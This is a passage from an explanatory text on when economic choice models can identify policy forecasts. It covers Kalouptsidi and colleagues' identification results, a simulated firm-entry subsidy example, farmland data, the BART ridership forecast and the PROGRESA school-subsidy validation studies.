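Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive a general condition for identification and apply it to the kinds of policy change economists usually study. The table gives the results when the analyst doesn't restrict the form of the payoffs. "Single choices" covers people who ignore the future and people whose choices don't affect their later situation.

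| Change | Choices over time | Single choices |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known amount to a payoff | Identified | Identified |
| Remove an option | Identified if the remaining options lead where they did before | Identified |
| Multiply every payoff by the same number | Identified | Identified |
| Multiply different options' payoffs by different numbers | Not identified | Not identified |
| Give one group all of another group's payoffs | Identified if both groups' situations evolve alike, and otherwise rarely | Identified |
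| Give one group another group's payoffs for some options only | Not identified | Not identified |
| Change how states evolve | Rarely identified | Identified |
| Add an option | Identified if its payoff and its later effects are known mixtures of existing ones | Identified if its payoff is such a mixture |

Removing an option can also remove a state. If nobody can drive, for example, nobody starts a month with a car. The prediction is still identified in the common case where the state consists of the person's last action and conditions she can't affect.

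The faulty car changed how states evolve, and the three sets of payoffs gave different forecasts of the commuter's response. Because the forecasts differed, the new conditions were useful for learning her payoffs, but nobody could have predicted her response from the old records alone.

The condition also affects Rust's famous forecast, from his model of engine replacement, of how often a bus company would replace engines if replacement became more expensive. The prediction is identified if the cost rises by a known sum. It isn't identified if the cost rises by 10%, perhaps with mechanics' wages, because the analyst would have to know the original cost. Rust could make the forecast because he had assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run.

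Single choices allow more predictions because they depend only on differences between payoffs, which we can infer directly from the choices. But the utility levels can still matter. In the fare trial, the bus's utility was 0.41 higher than the car's at a fare of 2. Utilities of 0.41 and 0 fit the trial as well as 5.41 and 5, but halving the bus's utility would leave 55% of the town on the bus in the first case and 9% in the second.

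### What a payoff formula adds

Analysts often assume that part of a payoff is proportional to something they can measure, such as a firm's sales profits or the return on an acre of corn. The rest is an unknown fixed amount for each action and situation, such as the cost of entering a market. If market conditions vary enough, analysts can infer the proportional part from choices, but still not the fixed amounts.

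An analyst who accepts such a formula can predict the response to any change in the measured returns. She can also predict what happens if market conditions become more volatile, even though that changes how states evolve. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published forecasts of this second kind rely on a formula that makes them identified. But those forecasts depend on the formula being right, because other payoffs would fit the same records and give different forecasts.

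### One firm, three sets of costs

The simulated firm that decides when to enter and leave a market shows how large the disagreement can be. Demand is high, medium or low. The firm's true entry cost is 9, its running cost is 5.5 a period, and it gets a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. One analyst sets the scrap value to zero and another sets the running cost to zero. Both models reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly. For example, both predict that when demand is medium, the firm enters 87.5% of the time if it is outside the market and stays 80.9% of the time if it is inside.

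Two subsidies then reduce the entry cost. The first pays a flat 0.9 and the second pays 10% of the cost, which is also 0.9 under the true costs. The table shows the forecasts for medium demand.

| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Running cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| **Flat subsidy:** enters | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Stays | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
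| Gain to a firm outside the market | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **10% subsidy:** enters | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Stays | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain to a firm outside the market | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

In the model without a scrap value, the entry cost is negative, so the firm receives 0.5 for entering. A subsidy that cuts the entry cost by 10% reduces this payment by 0.05. It therefore acts as a small tax, and the model predicts the wrong direction for every effect. In the model without running costs, the same subsidy is worth 11.35, and the firm constantly enters and leaves to collect it.

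Kalouptsidi and colleagues also make high, medium and low demand equally likely in every period. The analysts know the profits at each level of demand, so all the models again predict the same entry rate, 87.0%. But the forecasts differ when the firm faces the lower entry cost of a second market. The predicted chance of staying at medium demand is then 36.9% under the true costs, 66.7% without a scrap value and 0% without running costs.

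### Crop returns and a fertiliser tax

The same contrast appears in real data on American farmland. Each year a field's owner chooses whether to plant crops or use the land for something else, such as pasture. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared forecasts from the model that sets some switching costs to zero with forecasts from the model that uses resale prices instead. The data covered 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and 132 of them from 2008.

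Both models predict that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7% in the long run. They have to agree because this change affects only the part of the payoff that can be identified from the choices.

The second policy resembles a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field without crops for a year lets the soil recover, so the next crop needs less fertiliser. The policy therefore raises the cost of planting crops two years running by 10% of the benefit of a year's rest. The first model predicts that cropland would rise by 32%, and the second that it would fall by 16%.

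The models disagree because they estimate different benefits from resting the land. In the first model, planting costs an average of $722 an acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a year without them, so rest appears harmful and the tax works like a subsidy. In the model with resale prices, the two costs are $1,229 and $1,119, so rest has a small benefit. That seems more plausible, since farmers do rest their fields. But the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the $1,119 is $284 to $4,020. The study is better evidence that the assumed zeros determined the forecast than of what a tax would do.

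When a prediction isn't identified, the analyst can report bounds instead. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) does this for competing decision-makers and applies the method to airlines' choice of routes. Competition adds another source of uncertainty, because several outcomes may be possible even when payoffs are known. For example, a small route might support either of two airlines but not both.

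### Forecasting a railway before it opened

The strongest test of a forecast is to make it before the change happens. McFadden tested his logit model this way on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), San Francisco's new railway. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before they could use the service, and interviewed people again in 1975. As he recalls in Access Magazine (2002), the model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work, and it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. According to Access Magazine, BART also forecast a total ridership of 258,500 for 1975, but the actual figure was 131,400.

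The BART railway was a new option, so the forecast required an assumption about its payoff. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes how researchers fitted a logit model to 771 workers who travelled by car, carpool or bus before BART was available. The researchers then calculated journey times and costs for BART and assumed that people would otherwise regard it as they would a bus, so that walking to a BART station, for instance, would be like walking to a bus stop.

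Train's results are less impressive than McFadden's summary suggests. The model predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did. Train then removed this option from the model, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it, and compared the remaining shares.

| Journey to work | Full forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual without walking to BART |
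|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The last two columns match the figures in McFadden's article to the decimal for all four ways of travelling. This strongly suggests that the famous 6.3% is the revised figure, which the project calculated after learning where the model had failed. The full forecast of 12.3% was nearly twice the actual share and not much more accurate than the official one. The sample was also small. It contained roughly 635 workers, since four people made up 0.6% of it, and about 43 of them used BART. With a sample this size, the actual share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a match to within 0.1 points is partly luck.

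Train looked for the cause of the error. One possible cause is that logit overstates the total share of similar options, as with the red and blue buses. But while the full forecast put public transport's share 37% too high, two models that grouped the public transport options still put it 35% and 22% too high, so similarity was at most part of the problem. A model fitted after BART opened showed that people disliked walking to it for reasons that journey times and costs didn't capture. The project had also underestimated walking times to bus stops, because it took them from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines that didn't exist yet.

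McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. The payoffs that produced an accurate total were therefore wrong in ways that would matter to someone deciding where to build a station car park.

### Forecasting a school subsidy

A later test used a randomized experiment. In 1998 the Mexican government began a programme, PROGRESA, that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. Children had to attend at least 85% of the time, and the payments averaged about a quarter of family income. To measure the effect, the government started the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages and, about two years later, in another 186.

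Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, tried to predict the experiment's result without using it to fit their model. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to families in the later villages, and to families in the early villages before the payments began, so nobody in their data had received a subsidy.

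Todd and Wolpin could predict the effect of a subsidy because children's wages varied. A family that sends a child to school gives up the wage she could have earned, so paying the family 50 pesos for her attendance should affect the choice as much as lowering her wage by 50 pesos. They report that the model's predictions were close to the experimental results. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) is the final published version of the test.

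This was a more demanding test than BART's, because random assignment gave a reliable measure of the programme's effect. But the kind of prediction was favourable to the model, since the subsidy adds a known amount of money to one option and the wage data show how strongly families respond to money. The forecast could therefore succeed even if the model was wrong about how much parents value schooling in itself.

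Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, question whether the effect of wages can be used to predict the effect of subsidies. An extra peso may be worth more to a family when a child is in school and earns no wage than when she is working. They therefore used data from both groups of villages and let wages and subsidies have different effects. They also found that the programme raised children's wages, because fewer children were looking for work. Higher wages draw some children back out of school, and a model that holds wages fixed leaves out this effect. They found no effect of the programme on fertility, so the experiment gives little support for the fertility part of Todd and Wolpin's model.

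Earlier forecasts had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin describe a 1992 study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise in which a firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A model of forward-looking workers, fitted to data from before the offer, predicted retirements better than a simpler statistical model. In 1997 Keane and Wolpin used young men's careers up to age 26 to forecast their later jobs. Their model of forward-looking choice did better than a simpler one for white-collar jobs but worse for blue-collar jobs.

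### From a forecast to a gain or loss

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying a policy's effect on behaviour is necessary, but not always sufficient, for identifying its effect on welfare. Here "welfare" means the value the model assigns to a person's situation, so the result depends on the assumption that utility measures how well off she is.

A policy's welfare effect is identified if behaviour is identified and the policy changes neither the payoff of at least one option nor where that option leads. In the fare trial, that option is driving. Under logit choice, a commuter's expected welfare equals the utility of driving minus the log of the share who drive. Raising the bus fare doesn't change the utility of driving, so the change in welfare depends only on the share who drive. That share rises from 40% to 70%, so welfare changes by ln(0.4/0.7), or −0.56. Dividing by 0.63, the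 utility of a unit of money, gives a loss of 0.89 per commuter, which matches the full calculation.

This method fails if every option changes by an unknown amount. Suppose an employer moves to an office further away, which doubles the utility of both the bus and the car. The difference between them grows from 0.41 to 0.81, so the model predicts that 69% of commuters will take the bus, up from 60%. If driving originally had a utility of 0, expected welfare rises by 0.26. But if driving had a utility of −5, and the bus −4.59, expected welfare falls by 4.74. Both sets of utilities fit the trial results, and both would fit even a perfect record of how people travel to the new office.

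Policies that add known amounts to payoffs avoid the problem, which is why all three models of the firm agreed about the gain from the flat subsidy. Comparisons between groups often face it. If one town's commuters had another town's payoffs, we could predict that they would travel as people do in the other town, but not whether they would be happier. Liu and Lin note the same limit for competing firms. An analyst who knows a firm's payoffs only up to a constant can work out its best response to its rivals' actions, but not its absolute welfare.

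### When a successful forecast supports several accounts

A correct forecast favors one set of payoffs over another only if the two sets predict different behavior. If the government had introduced the flat entry subsidy and the firm had behaved exactly as predicted, the result would have fit an entry cost of 113.5, 9 or −0.5 equally well. The 10% subsidy could distinguish between the three models, because they predict different responses to it.

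The two PROGRESA studies used models that make different assumptions about people's aims, yet both models reproduced the programme's effect on enrolment. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents care about the number of children they have, their children's schooling, their own leisure and household consumption. In Attanasio and colleagues' model, the decision for each child is based on comparing the costs and benefits of more schooling, and fertility plays no part. Attanasio and colleagues, however, had used the experimental results to fit their model.

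Neither forecast shows whether the families were choosing well. McFadden thinks transport models based on self-interest are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from acting clearly against their interests, even when they misjudge the details. If so, a model can predict behaviour accurately even if it is wrong about how people decide. The forecast of BART's share is also equally accurate whether the noise in commuters' choices reflects taste or error.

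Allowing for mistakes can change how we evaluate a policy even when it doesn't change our predictions of what people will choose. Suppose a child in one of the villages could earn 10, and her parents send her to school only if the grant is at least 3. Schooling might be worth 7 to them, or it might be worth 12 and they underestimate it by 5. Both accounts predict the same choice for every possible wage and grant, just as the different planner–reward pairs all fit the smoker's behavior.

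With a grant of 4, the child goes to school. On the first account, the family moves from 10 to 11, a gain of 1 that costs the government 4. On the second, the family moves from 10 to 16, a gain of 6 for the same cost. If we count only this family and the cost of the grant, the programme does harm on the first account and good on the second.

A campaign telling parents how much more educated workers earn might help distinguish between the accounts. If the parents enrolled their daughter without a grant after hearing the figures, we would have some reason to think they had underestimated the benefits. If they still didn't enroll her, they might value schooling at 7. Or they might have already known the figures and given too little weight to the future, in which case schooling could still be worth 12.
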